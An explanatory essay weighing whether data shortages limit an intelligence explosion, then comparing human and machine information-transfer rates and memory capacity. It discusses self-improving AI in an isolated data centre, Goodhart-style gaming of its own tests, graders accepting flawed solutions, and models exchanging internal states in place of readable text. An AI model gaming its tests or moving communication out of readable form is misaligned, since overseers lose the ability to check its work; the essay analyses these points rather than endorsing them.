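Hinton and Pope focus mostly on how existing knowledge passes from one learner to another. But if nobody has found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a million copies of a model can share all their knowledge in a second and still have no cure. Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks this kind of missing knowledge will limit AI progress.

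Reed's May 2026 essay argues against a forecast popular at AI companies. In this forecast, AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds a better successor, and within about a year a data centre with little contact with the wider economy contains an AI that surpasses people at everything. Reed accepts that AI may come to do AI research, but he doubts that broad ability will quickly follow. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its own tests and to look superintelligent without being so.

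### Reed's argument

Reed starts from the premise that getting good at most things takes practice. He thinks the unevenness of language models supports this, since a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. Developers now fill many of the gaps with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. Somebody has to build each practice environment, and Mechanize, a start-up that does this work, describes one engineer spending a week to fix one observed failure. Reed admits that practice in one field may carry over to others better than he thinks, but he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate this by now.

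Reed's next premise is that the companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet is full of writing about tasks, but it holds few records of people doing them. He compares training on such writing to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code that people left online is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in AI programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position today.

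One possible reply is that AI will learn to manage with less data. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience, and current models are far less efficient than people. Reed answers that for most tasks the relevant data don't exist, and that even a thousandfold gain in efficiency is useless when there is nothing to learn from. This is true, but it shows only that an AI would have to learn by doing the work, and leaves open how long that would take. A newly hired nurse has no record of her new ward either, and she learns the job by doing it.

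Reed considers an AI that leaves the data centre already superb at learning on the job. He doubts that automated researchers could create one in isolation, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice will not fill the gap. First, the AI researchers would have trouble judging success at tasks they do not yet understand. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems: the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only as millions of them choose what to buy, so the information a simulator would need does not exist before a product is on sale. This seems right for a product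 unlike anything before it, but a company can already learn a good deal from past sales about the demand for a slightly better version of a familiar product.

Reed concludes that AI will gain most of its abilities outside programming through slow and expensive deployment across the economy. An AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, but that would also be slow and expensive.

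### What a data centre can and cannot discover

Some new knowledge needs no contact with the outside world. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is close to exhausting what it can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that it must learn from its own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more inside a computer by working with a proving system, software that checks whether each step follows from the ones before. Programs can also improve by writing code and running it, although the SWE-bench finding suggests that passing the tests is only part of writing good software.

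Other knowledge depends on facts that no computer contains. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained only on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics to explain physical problems, and that physicists got beyond Newton by running experiments. *You can't skip exploration* argues more generally that even the best reasoner, with all existing human knowledge, would have to experiment to discover anything new about how the world behaves. It could, however, choose better experiments and learn more from each result. A simulation can replace real experiments only as far as it is accurate, and its accuracy is hard to judge for a material or a disease that nobody understands yet.

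The data people already have probably still contains a lot to discover. *Human, All Too Human*, a short post by bturtel, takes a view close to Reed's. A commenter on the post argues that nobody has compared all the data humanity has collected, and that a capable AI could get somewhat beyond human knowledge in every field before it needed new observations. How far it could get is unknown.

Copies of an AI can speed up the planning and analysis of a medical trial, but not the wait for its results. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug prevents relapses in the year after treatment. The trial takes a year, whether one copy reads the result or a million do. Now suppose the researchers need three such trials, each designed in light of the one before, and that people take three months to plan each trial and analyse its results. The programme takes 3 × (12 + 3) = 45 months. If AI cut the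 planning and analysis time to zero, the programme would still take 36 months, which is only 1.25 times faster.

Experience is *parallel* when many copies or teams can gather it at the same time, and *serial* when each step depends on the result of the last. More copies add parallel experience but don't shorten a serial chain. They could help run a hundred three-year programmes at once and produce a hundred times as much knowledge, but each programme would still take three years.

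Researchers can sometimes save time by gaining experience in parallel instead of in sequence, but they then need more of it. Suppose each of the three trials compares ten options: ten drugs, then ten doses of the best drug, then ten schedules for the best dose. Running the trials in sequence takes 30 groups of patients and three years. Testing every combination at once takes one year but needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 groups. AI could make such a trial easier to organise, but it could not supply the patients. Testing everything at once also works only if the researchers can list all the options in advance, and they often run an experiment to learn what to try next.

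Self-driving cars show the same difficulty outside medicine. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, mastered chess in four hours. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that driving software also improved through repeated practice but took decades, because safety and practical limits slowed each round. A company can put thousands of cars on the road at once, but it has to see how one version drives before safely releasing the next.

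### Why Forethought expects a delay

The most detailed case against a data bottleneck is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which the research group Forethought published four months after Reed's essay. It distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of *quantity* means that developers need more of the same kind of data, such as more encyclopedia articles. A shortage of *quality* means that they need better demonstrations of skills the data already cover. A shortage of *coverage* means that the data leave out a skill altogether, as when a model has seen finished financial spreadsheets but never the steps an analyst took to build one. Reed worries mainly about coverage.

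Forethought also divides the future into three phases, in which the shortages have different effects.

| Phase | What runs short | Effect that Forethought expects |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level at AI research | Quantity and quality of general training data; coverage of research skills such as choosing experiments | Possibly a significant delay |
| AI rapidly improves its own software in a data centre | Quality beyond the best human work; coverage of newly invented methods | Probably no more than a doubling of the time this phase takes |
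| AI spreads through the economy | Coverage of most jobs | AI learns to do most work in competitive industries within about a year |

In Forethought's account, the middle phase begins when a company's AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Because AIs and people have different strengths, Forethought guesses that together they might be worth ten times the research effort of the people alone. If thinking accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the rest, ten times the research effort speeds up software progress by the square root of ten, or about threefold. AI progress as a whole would roughly double in speed, since it also depends on factors other than software. Forethought calls these numbers very rough.

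Two shortages would then slow AI progress. Developers today improve their data partly by extracting what experts already know, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce superior examples itself, using much more computation for each one. Forethought also expects a "paradigm tax". Current models understand the Transformer, the network design they run on, largely because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs that use it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist. A model that learns much less efficiently than a person will not master the new design from a few papers, so it may fall back below human level when working with its own invention.

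Even so, Forethought expects progress to keep accelerating. In its example, AI would take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If missing data made each step take 50 percent longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total would rise from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

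The result depends on the delay being proportional. If each step also had to wait for a one-year trial, the steps would take 16 and 13 months, and no later step could take less than 12. Forethought can reasonably ignore such waits in software research, where the experiments run on computers, but they are unavoidable in medicine. Forethought also says that a shortage of computing power, as distinct from data, "could very plausibly" block the explosion, so the title's confident claim covers only some of the possible obstacles.

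A sharper objection is that AI might never get through the middle phase unless it learns roughly as efficiently as people do. One reader of the newsletter edition argued that researchers need a sense of which experiments are worth running, and that only an efficient learner can keep this sense current as a field moves. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) finds it implausible that an automated researcher would discover how to build a child's basic ability to learn if it lacked that ability itself. Forethought accepts that inefficient learning will be a handicap, but thinks the number of AIs, their speed and their breadth of knowledge can make up for it until better methods arrive. Nobody has tested either claim on a system that does research without people.

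### Learning jobs from real data

For the last phase, Forethought relies on a distinction between a trained network and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. So an AI in a data centre might develop an efficient learning method and then use it to learn real jobs from about as much experience as a person needs. Chess and Go are a weak test of this, because both have fixed rules and a clear winner. The human brain is a better example, since its learning method evolved among hunters and now lets people learn string theory. Yet evolution tested that method in the real world throughout, and Reed says an isolated AI could not do this. Forethought replies that developers could do much better than evolution by creating a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones and on a few real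 ones, and revising it until it transfers.

The AI would still need real data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Reed told Transformer that he expects such a project to go much more slowly. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt would fail and developers would need time to learn to use the new kind of data. He thinks such delays could add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says that a shortage of top experts already limits this work. McIntyre is describing current methods, though, while Forethought assumes that by then AI can learn from messy recordings as people do.

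Forethought worries more that companies will refuse to share their data, because sharing it could hand their advantage to competitors. Its newsletter edition gives an example of three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the scarce remaining data and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, down from $2. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would earn more by holding out. A deal that could benefit everyone may therefore never happen, though Forethought is unsure how realistic the example is. It thinks many companies will agree to a more limited deal, in which an AI learns from a company's data but works only for that company. This protects the company's advantage but prevents the pooling that Patel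 and Hinton have in mind.

### What many deployed copies can add

Reed's argument counts against learning in isolation, but it is compatible with a large benefit from pooling experience once AI is at work in the world. A million copies that each work for a month gather about 83,000 years of experience in total. Patel expects each additional copy in the same job to add less. But if developers can combine what copies learn in different jobs, the slow deployment Reed describes could speed up a great deal as AI spreads.

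The copies would still gain most of their experience in parallel. A million copies that each managed a shop for a month would learn a lot about running shops, but not whether their customers come back the following year.

Companies would also have a reason to release their models sooner. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel notes that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally since February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, he argues, the company would have missed four months of learning from customers, and a rival with a worse model could have used the time to catch up.

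## How fast people and machines pass on information

Hinton's ratio of ten billion to one compares the bits in one exchange between AI copies with the bits in one spoken sentence. Measured rates for human speech are fairly consistent, at between 10 and 40 bits per second. Rates for machines range from a few hundred bits per second to a hundred billion, depending on whether the machines exchange text or weights, and on whether one counts every bit sent or only those that the receiver could not have predicted.

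### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measure the information rate of a task by counting the different things a person could have done in the time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. Whether a typist holds a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds makes no difference to the manuscript, so it doesn't count. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute. At five characters per word and one bit per character, the rate is

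2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

By the same count, a speaker who narrates a presentation at the recommended 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second.

The speed of fingers and tongues might be what limits people, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the competitor must take in 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes took in 5. Reading is somewhat faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second.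 According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng and Meister drew on earlier studies rather than running new experiments. They consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two.

The senses take in information far faster than people can pass it on. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million of them, giving it a capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fires 50 times a second and each impulse carries two bits, the nerve carries 100 million bits per second, less than a tenth of what the cones could send. The brain then reduces this to about ten bits per second, and Zheng and Meister think nobody has explained why.

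Elon Musk founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers because he thinks typing is too slow a way to communicate. Zheng and Meister predict that even through a direct connection, his brain would send the computer only about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could carry. If they are right, better hardware won't help people communicate much faster.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including those would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister consider a related objection, that the brain learns a great deal unconsciously from everything it sees. They answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly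 reorganised to match. Lines normally appear at all angles over 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Learning this restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

The kitten calculation is persuasive for something as simple as the angle of lines, but it doesn't show that learning to ride a bicycle takes equally few bits. Sauerbrei's objection also makes people compare worse with machines at passing on knowledge. However many bits a cyclist's unconscious corrections contain, the cyclist can't send them to a pupil, who has to learn them again through practice, whereas copying an AI model's weights copies such skills too.

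### Why another study found 39 bits per second

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found an information rate for speech about three times as high as Zheng and Meister's 13 bits per second. They recorded 170 adults reading 15 short texts aloud, with the same content in each of 17 European and Asian languages. For each language, they multiplied the syllables spoken per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, by the average information per syllable, which they estimated from separate collections of written text.

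The languages ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers averaged 6.63 syllables per second, ranging from 4.3 to 9.1. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tended to talk faster, so the languages differed less in information rate than in speed. The mean information rate was 39.15 bits per second with a standard deviation of 5.10, which puts about two-thirds of the recordings between 34 and 44.

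Most of the difference between 39 and 13 comes from how much context each method uses to predict what comes next. Coupé and colleagues took account only of the previous syllable in the same word. In the phrase "once upon a time", their method treats "time" as if nothing had come before it, although any English speaker could supply the word. For several languages they had only word frequencies, not running text, so they could not use earlier words. The estimate of one bit per character assumes a reader who uses the preceding text to guess what comes next. Zheng and Meister give the same reason for thinking that 39 is too high. Coupé and colleagues also left out pauses, which raised their figure.

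The lower number is better to compare with a language model, because a model also predicts each token from everything before it. Neither number measures how much of the information the listener already knew or would remember a week later.

### Copying a file of weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. An ordinary data-centre network link carrying 100 billion bits per second can send the file in 80 seconds. A person speaking day and night at 39 bits per second would need about 6,500 years to convey as many bits, or about 19,500 years at 13 bits per second.

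The transfer takes 80 seconds only if the link runs at full speed, excluding the time needed to load the weights into the processors. But even at one percent of full speed, it would take little more than two hours. Each machine that has the file can also pass it on. If the number of machines with a copy doubles every 80 seconds, a thousand have one after 13 minutes and a million after 27. A printed book can also reach a million people, but each of them still has to read it at a few tens of bits per second.

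Copying is a poor way to teach a machine that has already learned something, because the new weights replace the old ones and whatever they contained. A person who reads a book still keeps what she knew before. A company can therefore use copying to put the same engineer on a thousand projects, as Patel imagines, but not to combine what those copies learn afterwards. To share that, the copies have to exchange text, internal states or weight updates.

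### Text between models

Many AI systems already divide work among several models that send each other written messages. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed one such exchange, in which a small model wrote advice on an exam question and a second small model read the advice and answered the question. The first model took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, or about 61 tokens per second. English tokens average three or four characters, so at one bit per character each token carries roughly 3 bits. The message therefore travelled at about 180 bits per second, which is 14 times faster than speech measured the same way.

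The second model read its 332 tokens of input in 32 milliseconds, or over 10,000 tokens per second. If all the tokens had been new to it, it would have taken in about 31,000 bits per second. A language model reads so much faster than it writes because it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but must produce its own one at a time. These were very small models on a single processor, and larger ones will have different speeds. The result still suggests that machines' large advantage over people in handling text is in reading, and that slow writing limits how fast models can converse with each other.

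### Sending internal states

Researchers have therefore tried sending the numbers a model computes before it produces words, instead of the words themselves. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that pauses one model at a layer partway through its computation, combines the numbers there with those from another model, and lets the first model continue.

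Later systems mostly send the *KV cache*. When a Transformer reads a text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model uses these lists when it processes later tokens, so the program stores them in the cache to avoid computing them again.

| System | What one model sends another | Reported gain over sending text |
|---|---|---|
| *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* | Numbers from one intermediate layer | Up to 27.0 percent better results, with less than a quarter of the computation |
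| Fu and colleagues | A cache, which a small trained network converts for a different model | 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate, 2.5 times faster on average |
| Zou and colleagues | The full cache, between copies of one model | Up to 14.6 percent higher accuracy, about 4 times faster |

The system in the last row comes from *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Only the solver produces text. Each of the other three feeds its internal numbers back into itself, as a kind of unwritten reasoning, and then passes its cache to the next copy.

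*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, whereas different models generally need some conversion. Fu and colleagues had to train a converter, and they consider connecting large numbers of different models an unsolved problem.

In raw bits, a cache is enormous. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) gives the dimensions for Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights. It has 36 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers:

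36 × (8 + 8) × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token.

At 16 bits per number, this comes to about 1.2 million bits for a token that carries about 3 bits of information as text.

The other 1.2 million bits may add no information beyond the text itself. A copy with the same weights would compute the same cache from the same text, so sending the cache only saves it the reading. A cache can add more if the sender has reasoned for a long time about the text, or if the sender is a different model with knowledge that the receiver lacks.

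Fu and colleagues ran a control in which the same model was both sender and receiver, so the sender had no outside knowledge to contribute. On four sets of exam questions, the improvement over the receiver working alone was still 85 to 90 percent as large as with a different sender. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training the converter and processing the question twice, and only the rest can have come from what the other model knew.

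### A test with the wrong cache

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether receivers use the contents of the caches they get. They ran the system of Zou and colleagues normally in some trials, and in others they gave the receiver a cache from a different question. If the system works because the sender passes on useful information about the question, the wrong cache should make the answers worse.

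In the first test, the sender was given four secret facts, each linking two invented seven-letter words, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache about irrelevant facts, it got 23 to 25 percent right, roughly what it would get by guessing among four options. When the cache came from another question, the receiver chose that question's answer about 64 percent of the time, so it was evidently using the information in the cache.

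Cheng and colleagues then used ordinary test questions that the receiver could solve by itself. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68 percent whether it received the right cache or the wrong one. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. So it mattered a good deal that the cache looked normal, but hardly at all which question it was about. Across the three sizes of Qwen3 they tested, any benefit from the right cache was smaller than the 2.8 percent average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported for this arrangement.

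Fu and colleagues' converter did worse on the secret facts. The receiver scored about 23 percent whether it was given the right cache or the wrong one. This test puts their method at a disadvantage, because the method assumes that both models have read the same text, as *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) points out. Another system, KVComm, sends data from only 11 of the model's 36 layers and raised the score from about 23 to 32 percent.

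These results support a modest version of Hinton's case. Copies of one model can pass each other facts through internal states with almost no loss, and faster than by writing them out. But the four facts contained at most 56 random letters, or about 260 bits, while the cache used more than a million bits per token. A receiver that could already answer the question gained almost nothing from the cache.

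Caches, like everything in the context window, leave the weights unchanged. For lasting learning, Hinton relies on exchanging weight updates.

### How much of a weight update is new

An update to a trillion weights, at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. But a program calculates the update from the old weights and the data, and calculation cannot add information about the world that was in neither. Every copy of the model already has the old weights, so the other copies can learn no more about the world from the update than was in the data.

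We can measure that news with a language model's predictions. The *surprise* of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. If a copy reads a million new tokens at an average of 3 bits each, the total is 3 million bits.

The information in the update cannot exceed this limit. A compression program can use the model's own predictions to shrink the million tokens to a file of about 3 million bits. If the copy sends this file instead of the update, another copy with the same weights can unpack the text, train on it with the same settings, and end up with the same 8-trillion-bit update. The update therefore contains no information that the file lacks, even though it is about 2.7 million times longer. Zheng and Meister use the same reasoning to argue that a person's brain can hold no more than its genes and senses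 have supplied, however many synapses it has.

At full speed, the 100-gigabit link would carry the compressed file in 30 microseconds and the update in 80 seconds. Developers still have a good reason to send updates, because a copy that receives text has to train on it. If 10,000 copies sent each other everything they had read, each would have to repeat the training of all the others. Exchanging updates avoids this repetition, which saves a great deal of computation but uses more bandwidth.

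Models probably learn less from text than this limit allows. Some of the information in a document comes from word choices, such as "big" over "large", that a model has little use for remembering. A model also retains only a little of most of what it reads after a single gradient update. However, 3 bits per token is an average for fairly predictable prose. A table of measurements from a new experiment would contain more information per token, and video far more, although most of the information in video is visual noise.

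Hinton's better reply is that the limit leaves out the value of thinking. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs all follow from axioms, so in Shannon's sense they contain no information for a machine that could work out every consequence of those axioms. No real machine can do that, so a copy that receives weights trained on the proofs benefits from a huge calculation without repeating it. An update that carries few bits of information may therefore still be very valuable for skills that AI systems can practise inside a computer.

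That reply doesn't help much with facts that nobody can calculate. If a copy makes 1,000 sales calls, the record of which customers bought something contains at most 1,000 bits. The copy can also learn from what the customers said, but no more than their words contained. Sending what it learned to other copies as trillions of bits doesn't tell them anything more about the customers.

### What remains of Hinton's ratio

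A copy that has read a million new tokens since the last exchange can contribute at most 3 million bits of new information. That is 30,000 times Hinton's 100 bits per sentence, not ten billion times. But Hinton is talking about many copies, and their contributions add up if each has read something different.

| Copies, each with a million new tokens | Most news in the combined update | Ratio to a 100-bit sentence | Time to say it at 13 bits per second |
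|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million bits | 30,000 | 64 hours |
| 100 | 300 million bits | 3 million | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 30 billion bits | 300 million | 73 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3 trillion bits | 30 billion | 7,300 years |

Hinton's more cautious claim, that copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people, would fit an exchange among about a hundred copies. For one exchange to pass on a trillion bits of new information, about 330,000 copies would each have to read a million unfamiliar tokens between exchanges. In ordinary training, copies exchange updates after reading much less, as Hinton recommends, so each exchange passes on less new information.

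The table gives upper limits, calculated as if no two copies read the same thing and averaging the updates preserved everything each copy learned. The real total could be far lower.

The gap between machines and people is still very large, and it widens as the number of copies grows. Ten thousand people can also learn ten thousand different things at once, but each would have to hear from the others one at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that a person at a crowded party can follow only one conversation, even when following a hundred would be useful. Copies that average their updates receive all the contributions together, in a message no longer than a single copy's update.

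A faster link would not change the amount of news in the table, which depends on the number of copies and how much each has experienced. If a company deployed copies gradually, its advantage over human learning would also grow gradually. A sudden jump in progress would need some other cause, such as a company switching on shared learning when a million copies were already at work.

### Measuring what gets through

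The test with secret facts suggests a way to measure the gap directly, by counting what the receiver has learned instead of what the sender transmitted. Researchers could invent 10,000 facts, each with 16 equally likely answers. Knowing one of them is worth 4 bits, and knowing all of them 40,000. A sender would learn the facts and pass them on by speech, text, cache or weight update, while the researchers recorded the time and computation that both sides used. They would then question the receiver. If it gets a share a of the answers right, and its mistakes fall evenly on the 15 wrong answers, it has received

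4 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ ((1 − a) / 15) bits per fact.

An answer chosen from 16 equally likely options conveys 4 bits if answers are always correct. At 50 percent accuracy it conveys only about 1 bit, because nobody can tell which answers are correct. At 1 in 16, the accuracy of guessing, it conveys no information.

Human teachers and pupils could take the same test. The researchers would question people a week later and models in a new session, so that only lasting knowledge counted. Following Cheng and colleagues, they would also give some models an update from a copy that had learned different facts, to check whether any update of the right size would improve the score. They would need to confirm that the receiver kept all its earlier abilities. Because invented facts test only memory, they would have to repeat the experiment with a skill, such as playing an unfamiliar game well.

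Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 senders, each with its own set of facts, would give the most important number for Hinton's argument. If the receiver gains a hundred times as much from 1,000 senders as from 10, the ratios in the table are realistic. If its score levels off after the first few dozen senders, most of the advantage is lost when the updates are combined, no matter how fast the network is.

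## How much a brain and a language model can store

Copies of a language model can keep only what fits in their weights, however much information they send each other. Researchers have measured this limit fairly well, at a few bits per weight. Estimates for the human brain range from about a billion bits to over a million times as many, because some researchers count what people remember and others count how many different states their synapses could be in.

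### What people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information from experience a normal adult retains. He based his estimates partly on measured rates at which people gain and lose very long-term memories, and partly on how much information people need for tasks they do from memory. The estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

A made-up example shows how a memory test can yield a number of bits. Suppose people look at 1,000 photographs, and a month later they see each one next to a new photograph and have to say which is familiar. They would be right half the time by guessing. If they are right 90 percent of the time, each answer shows that they have kept

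1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits,

or about 530 bits for the whole set. Dividing by the viewing time gives the rate at which they formed lasting memories. This kind of test can come out too low, because a choice between two photographs never reveals more than one bit, even if the person could describe the picture in detail. Tests of recall and recognition also miss most of what people have learned about riding a bicycle.

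Landauer's total of a billion bits is at least plausible given how slowly people take in information. At Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second, someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 15 billion bits in 70 years. Landauer's total would be about 7 percent of that.

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) roughly estimated how much information a person stores in learning English. They made separate estimates for its sounds, the forms of its words, their meanings, how common each word is, and grammar. For example, a child who narrows down a word's meaning from 1,024 equally likely possibilities to one gains 10 bits. Their best guess for the total is 12.5 million bits, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. Most of this is word meanings. Grammar accounts for very little, even in their highest estimates. The total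 is about an eightieth of Landauer's estimate of a billion bits.

### What synapses could hold

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block was 6 thousandths of a millimetre wide and contained 449 synapses. Most of these were on spines, small knobs on the receiving nerve cell. A larger spine head generally means a stronger synapse.

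A range of synapse sizes can hold much information only if the brain sets each size precisely. To measure that precision, Bartol and colleagues compared pairs of synapses that connected the same nerve fibre to the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size is presumably noise. In 17 pairs from three rats, the typical variation in spine head size within a pair was only 8.3 percent, while across all the spines the largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

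Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many different sizes fit into that 60-fold range if an ideal observer must be able to tell each from the next 69 percent of the time. With 8.3 percent variation, each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one below it:

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes, and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse.

A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the exact choice matters little.

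Later measurements lowered the figure. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) found 24 distinguishable synapse sizes and put the information between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. The upper figure, log₂ 24, assumes that all sizes are equally common, but small spines greatly outnumber large ones, which lowers the entropy. Synapses in another part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, seem to hold less. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* reports 6.5 distinct sizes, or 2.7 bits. This rose to 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits, half an hour after the researchers induced a lasting strengthening of synapses. A reanalysis, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)*, found only 5 sizes and 2 bits in untreated dentate tissue.

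The brain's total capacity is the capacity of each synapse multiplied by the number of synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives estimates of that number from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. With 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each, the brain could hold 470 trillion bits, or 59 terabytes. The lowest and highest assumptions give 2.5 and about 590 terabytes. All three totals extrapolate from a few hundred rat synapses to the whole human brain.

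### Why the estimates differ so much

The middle structural estimate is 470,000 times Landauer's. Much of this gap exists because the two methods measure different things, as Landauer stressed in the title of a 1988 article, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. A person who takes in 15 billion bits in a lifetime, not counting unconscious learning, and forgets none of them would fill only 0.003 percent of a 470-trillion-bit store.

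The structural estimate may also be too high. It counts the synapse sizes that someone with a microscope could tell apart, but the brain has to recover the information through its own unreliable signals. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes this count of states from what a network can store and safely retrieve. By Bartol and colleagues' formula, a synapse that transmits only half of the signals it receives would need to receive about 145 to reduce the random variation to 8.3 percent. One that transmits a tenth of them would need about 1,300. Many synapses may also duplicate what others store, or support functions such as vision and movement, which memory tests don't measure.

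A count of bits per synapse leaves out information in the wiring. If a new synapse could form in any of 100 places, its location could hold another log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The total also isn't simply the sum of the bits in each synapse. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reports that there was no established way to calculate how much information a network's connections store. The study developed a method for one simplified type of network and found that its synapses interact synergistically, which means that together they carry information that no single synapse does.

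Landauer speculated that the brain uses its seemingly excess hardware to retrieve facts flexibly and combine them in creative ways. He thought this might require far more capacity than storing the facts themselves.

### Filling a language model

To measure how much a language model can store, researchers can train it on more and more data until it retains no more, which nobody can do with a brain. But it is hard to decide what counts as stored, because a model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have memorized the answer or may have learned to multiply.

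Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate these by compression. They compare the trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data. Suppose a program needs 100 bits to encode a particular sentence with the reference model's predictions, but only 40 with the help of the trained model. The trained model must then contain 60 bits about that sentence in particular, beyond what anyone who knew English could predict. Morris and colleagues call this *unintended memorization*. Formally, it is

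H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

where X is the data, Θ the true pattern behind the data and Θ̂ the trained model. Information about the pattern itself counts as generalization.

Researchers measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each sequence 704. The models had between about 80,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. Each model memorized more as the number of sequences grew, until it reached a ceiling. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Across sizes, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

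When Morris and colleagues stored each weight in 32 bits instead of 16, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Most of the bits in a file of weights therefore do not hold retrievable data.

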